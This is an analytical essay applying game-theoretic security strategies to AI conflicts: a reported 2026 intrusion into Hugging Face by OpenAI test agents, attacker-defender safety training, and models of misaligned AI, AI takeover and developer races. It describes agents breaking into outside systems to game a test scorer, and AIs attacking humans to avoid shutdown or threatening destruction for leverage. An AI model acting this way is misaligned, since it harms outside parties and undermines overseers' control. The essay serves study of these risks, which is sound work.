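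In many security games, a defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker has been watching its patrols. The paper proves that if every guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, then any optimal commitment is also an equilibrium strategy. If a commitment let the attacker gain more than the minimax strategy allows, the defender could guard each of the attacker's favourite targets a little more while keeping them the favourites, and would do better wherever the attacker struck. An optimal commitment must therefore be a minimax strategy.

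Police at Los Angeles International Airport used ARMOR, a program built on this model, to place road checkpoints and dog patrols. Each patrol covers one place at a time, so the condition holds. It doesn't hold for IRIS, which assigns US federal air marshals to flights, because a marshal has to fly a whole tour and return to the starting point. A marshal could leave one leg unprotected by travelling as an ordinary passenger, but an attacker would have to believe that the marshal wouldn't step in. Both programs compute commitments rather than security strategies, and neither treats the conflict as zero-sum.

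When guards have to cover targets in fixed groups, the defender's payoff can be much higher with commitment than in equilibrium. In one example, a single guard protects either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker is interested only in the first pair. If the defender commits to guarding that pair half the time, the attacker strikes target 1 and the defender gets 9.5. In equilibrium, the defender guards the pair all the time, so the attacker strikes target 2 and the defender gets −2. Such games seem to be uncommon. In the paper's experiments, which used 1,000 random games for each of many settings, the optimal commitment failed to be an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6% of games with a single strike.

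With several strikes at once, it fails much more often. That is the more realistic case for computer networks, where an intruder rarely has to stop at one machine. Suppose the defender has one guard and the attacker can strike two of three targets:

| | Defender's payoff: guarded, unguarded | Attacker's payoff: guarded, unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | −10, −11 | 1, 3 |
| Target 2 | 0, −3 | 0, 2 |
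| Target 3 | 0, −3 | 0, 2 |

A guard at target 1 saves the defender only 1, so in equilibrium the defender guards targets 2 and 3 half the time each. This is also its security strategy. The attacker always strikes target 1 and one of the others, and the defender loses 12.5 on average. If the defender can announce its strategy, it does better to guard target 1 slightly more than two-thirds of the time and split the rest equally between targets 2 and 3. The attacker then prefers to strike targets 2 and 3, and the defender loses only about 5.

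Equilibrium and minimax strategies also differ in this game. The attacker can earn 4 against the equilibrium strategy but only about 3.3 against the announced one. A guard that does little to limit the damage can still be worth posting if the attacker sees it and attacks elsewhere.

### Payoffs in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into other companies' environments.

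The agents' goals are the harder part of the payoff table to fill in. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. The research organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive. Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

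This finding is somewhat uncertain because METR had about 1,300 long transcripts, left much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and couldn't query the main model involved. But Hugging Face's own investigation supports it. Adrien Carreira, who worked on that investigation, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The numbers in this table are invented, but their order follows from these accounts:

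| Outcome | Hugging Face's payoff | Agents' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No intrusion | 0 | 0 |
| Agents get in and learn how the scorer works | −3 | 2 |
| Agents get in and learn nothing useful | −3 | −1 |
| Agents get in and destroy users' data | −10 | −1 |

If the agents gain nothing from the attack, their payoff is −1, because they used up effort they could have spent on their tasks. The outcomes don't lie on a falling line, so the conflict wasn't zero-sum. Both sides would have preferred no intrusion to one that taught the agents nothing, and the actual intrusion was close to the latter. METR says activity against Hugging Face dropped partly because the agents found nothing that helped them trick the scorer.

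The attack was also unnecessary for the agents' own purposes. They could already produce the string that counted as an answer, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. METR believes OpenAI never implemented this check. Giving the agents solvable tasks, or describing the scoring accurately, would probably have removed most of their reason to attack, without harming Hugging Face.

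Only OpenAI could have made those changes, which makes it a third player. It wanted valid test results and no intrusion, so its interests were closer to Hugging Face's than to those of the agents it was running. The agents were nearly a single player by Williams's rule. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, though METR also records conflicts among them.

#### What a worst-case defence would have cost

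Suppose Hugging Face can watch only one of two stores at a time, one holding records of the test and the other holding users' data. If an intruder enters the unwatched store, Hugging Face loses 1 for the test records or 5 for the users' data. It loses nothing if the intruder enters the watched store. These numbers are invented too. Hugging Face's security strategy is to watch the users' data five-sixths of the time.

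| Defender's strategy | Expected loss if intruders want the test records | Expected loss if intruders want to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Watch users' data 5/6 of the time | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Always watch the test records | 0 | 5 |

If METR is right about the motive, the worst-case defence loses 0.83 for nothing. But the defender has to be fairly sure of the motive before it drops that defence. If w is the probability that the intruders do whatever hurts most, always watching the test records is better only when

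5w < 5/6, that is, when w < 1/6.

Hugging Face could not have been that sure in July, because METR based its finding on records of the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI held. Intruders indifferent to harm may also cause it by accident, and some of these agents crashed their own runs while experimenting. I think preparing for the worst was reasonable at the time, even though the agents turned out to be pursuing something else.

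A security strategy takes the opponent's payoffs as given, but a developer can try to change them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists further alignment training among its planned measures, along with better isolation of its research systems and monitoring of the models' written reasoning. The training is meant to change what an agent tries to do, while better isolation limits the actions available to it.

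### Training attackers and defenders against each other

Attackers also target language models directly, by writing prompts meant to draw out harmful answers or by hiding instructions in documents that a model will read. Since 2025, several groups have trained attacking and defending models against each other, and some have made the game zero-sum to get a safety guarantee.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have a single model play both roles. As attacker, it rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look dangerous. As defender, it answers. In the theoretical version of the game, a reward model gives each answer a score r between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one at least 0. The defender tries to raise the expected score and the attacker to lower it:

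min over attackers of [max over defenders of the expected value of r].

The theorem is that at an equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. If it gave an unsafe answer to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the score to −1. But the defender could then do better by refusing every request, which scores at least 0, so the pair of strategies wouldn't be an equilibrium.

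The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Training has to reach an equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't show that it will.
- "Safe" means safe according to the reward model, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm that the reward model misses.
- Refusing must never score below 0.
- The attacker can use only the moves in the model, so the guarantee doesn't cover unmodelled ones.

The training rewards also include terms that the theorem leaves out, such as a bonus for correct formatting. Liu and colleagues treat these as approximate constraints on what each player may do, and argue that the theorem still holds for the constrained game. But one constraint forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, while the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything. The proof for the constrained game therefore needs a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses harmful requests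 and answers harmless ones safely. Such a defender must already be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is much of what the training is supposed to teach.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier theorem guarantees safety only on average. Given a prompt that the attacker never sends in equilibrium, a defender could answer unsafely one time in ten, and perfectly otherwise, and still average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. *MAGIC* requires the defender to give a best response to each prompt separately, including those the attacker doesn't send. Every answer the defender might give then has to score at least as well as a safe refusal, so none can be unsafe.

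This stronger guarantee depends little on the attacker. Any defender that always picks the highest-scoring answer is safe if a safe refusal is always available. Getting a model to do this on new prompts is the hard part, and the attacker helps by supplying difficult ones to practise on. Wen and colleagues say that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, so they approximate it by training the two sides in turn.

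Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the game shouldn't be zero-sum. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way of declining. They say this makes the attacker's task too easy, so training doesn't get close to the equilibrium and the defender isn't robust. Their attacker instead earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

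This is an objection to zero-sum training in practice. It doesn't refute the theorem, because a defender at an exact equilibrium wouldn't produce gibberish if declining scored better. But changing the attacker's reward gives up the guarantee that an equilibrium defender has in a zero-sum game, which holds whatever the attacker wants. In the game that Paulus and colleagues use, the defender prepares for an attacker with particular aims and gets little practice against one that would be content with gibberish.

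Results so far favour training the attacker and defender together, but they don't settle which reward is best. Liu and colleagues report that their zero-sum method cut the success rate of attacks on already safety-trained models by up to 95%. Paulus and colleagues report that their defender was safer than one trained with Liu and colleagues' method and at least as useful as the original model, but they ran this comparison themselves, on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

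The largest effort of this kind is also not strictly zero-sum. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. The attacker is rewarded for a successful attack, and the defender for resisting the attack and completing its original task. If an attack fails but distracts the defender from its task, neither side earns its reward. The attacker also trains against a varied population of defenders, so it doesn't just learn the quirks of one.

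OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.2. GPT-Red found working attacks on all the earlier GPT-5-series models. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6, which the company calls its most robust model yet against hidden instructions. But Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

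## Applying the test to contests for power and resources

Intruders and the owners of computer systems usually share some interests, because an attack can harm both. Rivals for power can also both lose if their contest destroys what they want to influence. Their interests look more opposed, though, because one side's share of the world's influence can grow only if another's shrinks. We therefore need to check the payoffs in conflicts between aligned and unaligned AI systems, between people and a misaligned AI, and between rivals racing to build AI.

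### Aligned against unaligned AI systems

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people it works for want, and unaligned if it pursues something else. Suppose people with aligned systems control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) asks whether people can then expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to eventually be used as they want.

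They can if his strategy-stealing assumption holds. Under this assumption, for any strategy the unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. The name comes from a type of game theory argument in which one player uses a strategy that the other could have used.

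#### Taylor's theorem

The argument relies on a theorem in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, by Jessica Taylor, who also proposed the quantilizer. Each of n players chooses an action, and player i receives a share sᵢ that depends on all the actions and on some unknown facts X about the world, with

sᵢ ≥ 0 and s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1.

The game is symmetric, so a player's share depends on what all the players do, not on who they are. Taylor proves that a coalition can get an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever X is, if it contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players and knows the other players' policy. Here k is a whole number above 1.

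With k = 100, the coalition has 99 of every 100 players. It splits into 99 groups, each as large as the minority, and each group draws its actions independently from the minority's mixed strategy. All 100 groups play the same way, so by symmetry each expects 1/100 of the total. The coalition doesn't need to know X, because copying the minority's policy also copies whatever knowledge went into it.

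A copying strategy isn't a security strategy, because it depends on what the opponent does. But the majority also has a security strategy if there are finitely many actions and both coalitions either know X or assign the same probabilities to its possible values. The coalitions then play a two-player constant-sum game. The minority has no policy that holds the majority below (k − 1)/k, since the majority could copy any policy it knew. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the majority therefore has a single mixed strategy that guarantees it (k − 1)/k against every minority policy.

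Copying does have one practical advantage, because only players in the same group need to share a source of randomness, whereas the majority's security strategy may require all its members to share one and keep it secret. Taylor notes that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

A majority can't always get a share in proportion to its size. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, and those who chose the less common colour split the prize equally. A coalition of two picks one of each. The other three do best by picking two of one colour and one of the other. Each coalition then has one winner, so 60% of the players get 50% of the prize.

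Taylor also points out that copying is harder outside the model, because the right way to gather resources depends on a group's location. A group with nothing to mine can't copy a neighbour's plan to dig a mine. It would need to copy the neighbour's way of choosing a plan to suit its situation, and it isn't obvious how to infer that from the neighbour's behaviour.

#### When the total can shrink

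To apply the falling-line test, let each side's payoff be the percentage of all resources it ends up with.

| Outcome | People's payoff | Unaligned AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their shares | 99 | 1 |
| The AI gains half | 50 | 50 |
| The contest wastes a tenth of everything | 89.1 | 0.9 |
| The AI destroys everything | 0 | 0 |

When nothing is lost, the outcomes lie on the line u₂ = 100 − u₁. Outcomes with waste or destruction lie below it. The verdict therefore depends on influence always adding up to the same total. If the contest can waste at most w points, the sum of the two payoffs varies by at most w, so caution can lower people's payoff by at most w against a maximizer. This limit is reassuring if w is 1, but useless if w is 100, since only 100 points are at stake.

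Christiano gives a reason to expect little waste. People's eventual capabilities depend mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet affect. Colonizing space sooner would bring more of those stars within reach, but present decisions change the timing by only decades, while astronomical events take billions of years.

He also lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and threats are one of them. The AI with 1% might threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority can't copy this strategy, because it has far more to lose. Suppose people can refuse or hand over half, and handing it over ends the danger. Refusing has a worst case of 0, so the security strategy is to hand over half and keep 50. But carrying out the threat would cost the AI its own 1, so a maximizer that hasn't committed itself would back down, and caution would have cost people 49 points. If d is the probability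 that the AI carries out the threat, refusing is better on average when

99(1 − d) > 50, that is, when d < 0.49.

If the AI could destroy everything even after getting its half, every choice would have a worst case of 0, and the security rule would give no guidance. Christiano has no strong view on how serious the problem of threats is, but can imagine it being very serious.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has repeatedly criticized the assumption, gives an example in which one side gains because it minds ruin less. At most one of two sides, A and B, can win, and winning is worth 3 to either. A gets 2 if B wins, B gets 0 if A wins, and both get 0 if neither wins. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and otherwise ruins both. If A passes, B has the same options, and if B passes too, each wins half the time. B would press the button,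 because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than the 1.5 it expects from passing. A therefore expects 1.2 from passing, compared with 1.8 from pressing and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders.

Surrender is also A's security strategy, and no other strategy would have given A a higher payoff. A loses because of its payoffs. It prefers B's victory to ruin, while B is indifferent between A's victory and ruin. A wouldn't gain by copying B's strategy unless it also became indifferent between B's victory and ruin.

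Wei Dai also objects that rivals may burn resources in order to claim more. Suppose two sides each own 100 units and compete for another 200, which they divide in proportion to the amounts c₁ and c₂ that they burn:

u₁ = 100 − c₁ + 200 × c₁/(c₁ + c₂).

Apart from the extra 100, these are the payoffs in Hargreaves Heap and Seven's model of arms and production, with R = 100. In equilibrium, each side therefore burns 50 and ends up with 150, although both would have 200 if they could agree to burn nothing and split the prize. A quarter of all the resources is lost, so the game is far from zero-sum, yet a cautious side gives up almost nothing, as in that model. How much rivals would burn in space depends on physics. If a small fraction of a star's energy can send probes at close to the speed of light, burning more would gain them very little.

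He also objects that value may not be proportional to resources. If value rises faster than resources do, two equal sides may both prefer a coin toss for everything to an even split, which again gives them a shared interest.

#### Strategies that a side cannot or will not copy

Most of the other failures Christiano lists break the symmetry without changing the total. He considers alignment the most important. If capable AI systems inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, "build a very capable AI" would be a good strategy only for someone who wants paperclips. People are also fragile, so an AI can threaten them with a plague that wouldn't harm it. They may be easier to persuade of simple values than of subtle ones. And AI systems with explicit goals may more easily agree on a compromise and act together.

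In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai argues that an AI that defers to its users can't match one that plans freely. A person playing chess against a superhuman program may see that the program is gaining better positions, but can't stop it without handing every move to another program. Christiano replies that the aligned AI would search for strategies in the same way as its rival, rather than watch the rival and copy it. It would aim for resources that are useful for many goals and ask its users later what to do with them. Wei Dai doubts that people could stay in control this way, because the users may fail to see which resources matter.

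Some strategies are available to both sides, but only one is willing to use them. Wei Dai suggests that an unaligned AI might choose methods that involve a lot of suffering so that others won't copy it. Christiano isn't sure this is possible. Refusing to use such methods limits a side's permitted actions, so it lowers that side's guarantee exactly when it rules out every security strategy. Suppose two equal sides settle who gets everything by rock-paper-scissors and split the prize if they tie. A side that refuses to play scissors can guarantee an expected share of only 1/3 instead of 1/2, which it does by playing paper twice as often as rock.

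A large majority can have some scruples and still keep most of its influence. If scruples halve the influence that people gain from each unit of resources, people with 99% of the resources still end up with about 98% of the influence. Christiano considers a harder case, where the AI uses all its resources to influence the future and people use only a tenth of theirs. The AI's share then rises from 1% to around 10%. He regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority could reverse by taxing savers.

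The outlook is worse if the advantage compounds. If the unaligned side's resources grow 1% a year faster than everyone else's, it catches up with a 99% majority in about 460 years. Christiano accepts that strong scruples about how to gain resources probably break the assumption unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to reason from. He adds that a majority can often stop a minority from doing something bad instead of copying it.

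In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) is less confident. He separates two problems that people often treat as one. The first is that arms races and wasteful colonization leave every side worse off than some alternative. This gives all sides a reason to coordinate, and he is fairly optimistic that they can. The second, harder problem is that some values may win because of their content. His main example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximizer would rather not burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. A locust has no such reason to hold back, so an agreement to burn less would not appeal to it.

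When one side is a locust, the two sides no longer share an interest in avoiding waste. If the locust counts every unit burned by anyone as a gain, and the other side counts every unit preserved as a gain, their payoffs always add up to the total stock. The game is then zero-sum, and a security strategy is optimal. But if locusts have the better position, that strategy may still guarantee the other side very little.

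How low depends partly on whether defence is easier than attack in space. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that it is at about 80% and expects unrestrained locusts to destroy about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require preventing or restraining such competitors, but warns that the control needed could turn into tyranny or stagnation.

### People against a misaligned AI

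Locusts are an extreme case. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers a misaligned AI of roughly human ability, meaning one strong enough to have some chance of escaping control but not strong enough to fight humans without risk. The paper treats AIs as one player and humans as another, and each can attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, while the AI attacks by doing anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Both sides have reason to make an attack permanent, because a weakened opponent could recover and strike back.

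| AI's payoff, humans' payoff | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

The payoffs fail the falling-line test because both sides prefer peace to mutual attack. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both cautious players and maximizers attack, and each side gets 1000.

The paper's case for these payoffs starts from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company has a strong incentive to replace a misaligned system with one that serves it better, and the state would back the company if the system resisted. Legal penalties can't deter an AI that already expects to be shut down. The company also gains most of the benefit of a shutdown, while everyone who might help it shares the risk of retaliation, which is a reason to doubt that humans are one player.

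Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the conflict could instead be an assurance game (a stag hunt) or a game of chicken. This table compares their numbers with invented ones for those two games:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ignore | 3000 | 3000 | 3000 |
| Attack an opponent that ignores | 5000 | 2500 | 5000 |
| Ignore an opponent that attacks | 0 | 0 | 1000 |
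| Both attack | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| Security strategy | Attack | Attack | Ignore |
| Payoff to each of two cautious players | 1000 | 1000 | 3000 |

In the assurance game, as in the earlier stag hunt, caution can lower a player's payoff, and a player should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. In chicken, two cautious players keep the peace, but a maximizer that expects its opponent to be cautious attacks and gets 5000. Planning for the worst therefore means attacking if a side that is attacked does better by having attacked too, and holding back otherwise. Salib and Goldstein assume that such a side does better, because they think offence has the advantage.

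#### Changing the AI's payoffs

One proposal would give AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans then exploit the AI instead of attacking it, and the AI can attack or obey. If it obeys, it gets 1500 and humans get 3500. Obeying is now the AI's security strategy, because its worst case is 1500, compared with 1000 for attacking. Humans' security strategy is to exploit, and the two strategies form the only equilibrium, so caution is optimal for both sides.

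This arrangement is fragile. Let T be the payoff from attacking an opponent that doesn't fight back, and t the part of it that the protections transfer to the AI. The AI obeys only if t > 1000, and humans prefer exploiting the AI to ignoring it only if T − t > 3000. Both can hold only if

T > 4000.

The original table has T = 5000, which leaves room for a transfer. Salib and Goldstein show that with T = 3999 no transfer works, although the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They also doubt that humans would keep their word, because every unit the protections give the AI comes from humans. If humans expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to attack while they still can.

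Salib and Goldstein prefer giving AIs rights to make contracts, hold property and sue, because trade can make both sides better off. For example, people might offer computing power in return for a cure for a disease. No court could enforce a contract in which the two sides promise not to destroy each other, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. But many small contracts are enforceable, and their gains add up over time. Salib and Goldstein argue that these gains can make peace worth more than a successful attack.

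The first table gives a rough idea of how much trade is needed. Suppose peaceful trade adds G to each side's 3000. Once G exceeds 2000, a player that expects peace no longer gains by attacking. But a player that keeps the peace and is attacked still gets 0, so attacking is still the security strategy. Keeping the peace is better on average only if the probability that the opponent also does so is above

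1000/(G − 1000).

This is 1/2 for G = 3000 and 1/10 for G = 11,000. As trade grows, a player gives up more by following a strict worst-case rule, but that rule never selects peace.

Forethought proposes making the AI risk-averse, which would directly change its payoffs. Suppose that attacking humans who hold back gives the AI an even chance of 10,000 units of resources or nothing, while peace gives it 3,000 for certain. An AI that cares only about its average payoff would attack, because the gamble averages 5,000. An AI with constant absolute risk aversion of α = 0.0002 per unit would value the gamble at about 2,830 and prefer peace. But humans would still gain by attacking, and an AI that expects an attack still has reason to strike. Training the AI to be risk-averse therefore isn't enough unless humans can also credibly promise not to attack it.

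#### When there is nothing to trade

All these schemes assume that the AI loses something by fighting. Salib and Goldstein set aside AIs so powerful that they could overpower humanity reliably. Such systems may need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. If taking everything costs an AI nothing, and its payoff rises in proportion to its resources, the possible outcomes look like this:

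| Outcome | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes everything | 6000 | 0 |
| Even split | 3000 | 3000 |
| Humans keep everything | 0 | 6000 |

These points lie on a downward-sloping line, so a gain for one side is a loss for the other and bargaining is pointless. Planning for the worst is optimal here, which means the pessimistic view gives caution its strongest theoretical support. But caution also achieves least in this case, because it guarantees humans nothing against an AI that always wins.

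Unbounded aims alone don't produce this result. An AI that wants unlimited resources still prefers a peaceful 5500 to a war that leaves it with an expected 5000. The room for a deal disappears when the AI loses nothing by using force. Salib and Goldstein think this point may come later than many people expect, because people can be worth trading with even if AIs are better than they are at every task. An AI gains by leaving a task to people if its own time is worth more elsewhere. That argument holds only if trading with people is worth more to the AI than using the land, energy and materials that keep them alive.

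### Developers and states racing

The political scientist James Fearon made the general point about losses from using force in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 to each. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce each state's payoff by 0.1.

| Outcome | State 1's payoff | State 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
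| Peaceful division, with x for state 1 | x | 1 − x |
| War | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The peaceful divisions lie on a falling line, and war lies below it. Any x between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both states, and the width of this range, 0.2, is their total loss from fighting. Fearon therefore asks why rational states ever fight. He answers that each may have private information about its strength and a reason to bluff, they may be unable to commit to an agreement, or, less often, they can't divide what they are fighting over.

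The security rule gives state 1 no reason to prefer negotiating to attacking at once. State 1 can guarantee 0.5 by going to war, and it can't guarantee more because state 2 can always start a war itself. Demanding 0.6 and fighting only if state 2 refuses also guarantees 0.5.

A first-strike advantage favors attack over caution. Suppose that striking first raises a state's chance of winning by 0.1, and that the advantages cancel out if both strike. State 1 then gets at least 0.5 by attacking, but only 0.4 if it waits and state 2 strikes, so its security strategy is to attack. The range of deals also shrinks to a single point, x = 0.6, and a larger advantage would eliminate that too.

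An AI race could create the same problem even without a weapon that favours surprise. If a state expects its rival to gain a decisive lead through AI next year, a fair division today may not prevent a war, because the rival can't credibly promise to be moderate once it is ahead.

#### Accidents that hurt every racer

The main loss that developers share is an accident. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can improve their chances by skimping on safety. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

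A simplified version with two teams and two choices is enough for the test. A hasty team always beats a careful one, and two teams that make the same choice are equally likely to win. A careful winner causes no accident, while a hasty winner causes one with probability r. With e = 1 and r = 0.6, the payoffs are:

| | Rival careful | Rival hasty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.4 | 0 |
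| Hasty | 0.4, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 |

The security strategy is to rush. A team that plans for the worst from its rival takes less care to avoid accidents, because its worst case is losing to a hasty rival. Two such teams get 0.2 each. If both were careful, they would get 0.5 each, and that outcome is also an equilibrium. A team should be careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful too.

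The risk of an accident decides how costly this worst-case rule is. If r is 0, a safe win for one team is the other's loss, the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, and rushing is optimal. If r is 0.2, both teams would still gain by being careful together, but each would rush even if it knew the other was being careful, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In general, a team prefers to match a careful rival when

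r > e/2.

Reducing enmity therefore helps even if the technology stays equally dangerous. With r = 0.2 and e = 0.2, two careful teams get 0.9 each and neither wants to rush. But for any e above 0, a team that faces a hasty rival does better by rushing too, so the security strategy is still to rush. Rushing now guarantees 0.72, 0.18 less than each team gets when both are careful.

In the full model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams differ in skill and can choose any level of safety. More teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Information can also increase it, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut safety, while one that doesn't know where it stands may be more careful. Openness about capabilities could therefore make a race more dangerous unless the teams have some way to commit to safety.

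The following table compares the conflicts on the assumptions used for each.

| Conflict | What is opposed | What is shared | Security strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned against unaligned AI, fixed total | Shares of influence | Nothing | Optimal |
| Aligned against unaligned AI that threatens destruction | Shares of influence | Avoiding destruction | Costly if the threat is empty |
| Rivals burning resources to claim more | Shares of the prize | Avoiding waste | Nearly free in the example |
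| Preservers against locusts | Whether resources are kept or burned | Nothing | Optimal, but may guarantee little |
| Humans against a moderately powerful AI | Control of resources | Avoiding mutual attack, gains from trade | Optimal in a prisoner's dilemma, costly in an assurance game |
| Humans against an AI that loses nothing by fighting | Control of resources | Nothing | Optimal, but may guarantee nothing |
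| States bargaining in the shadow of war | Division of the prize | Avoiding the costs of war | Undetermined, or attack if striking first pays |
| Developers racing | Who wins | Avoiding an accident | Costly if accidents are likely enough, optimal if they are rare |
| Defender against intruder | Control of the system | Avoiding pointless attacks and damage | Undetermined until the intruder's aims are known |
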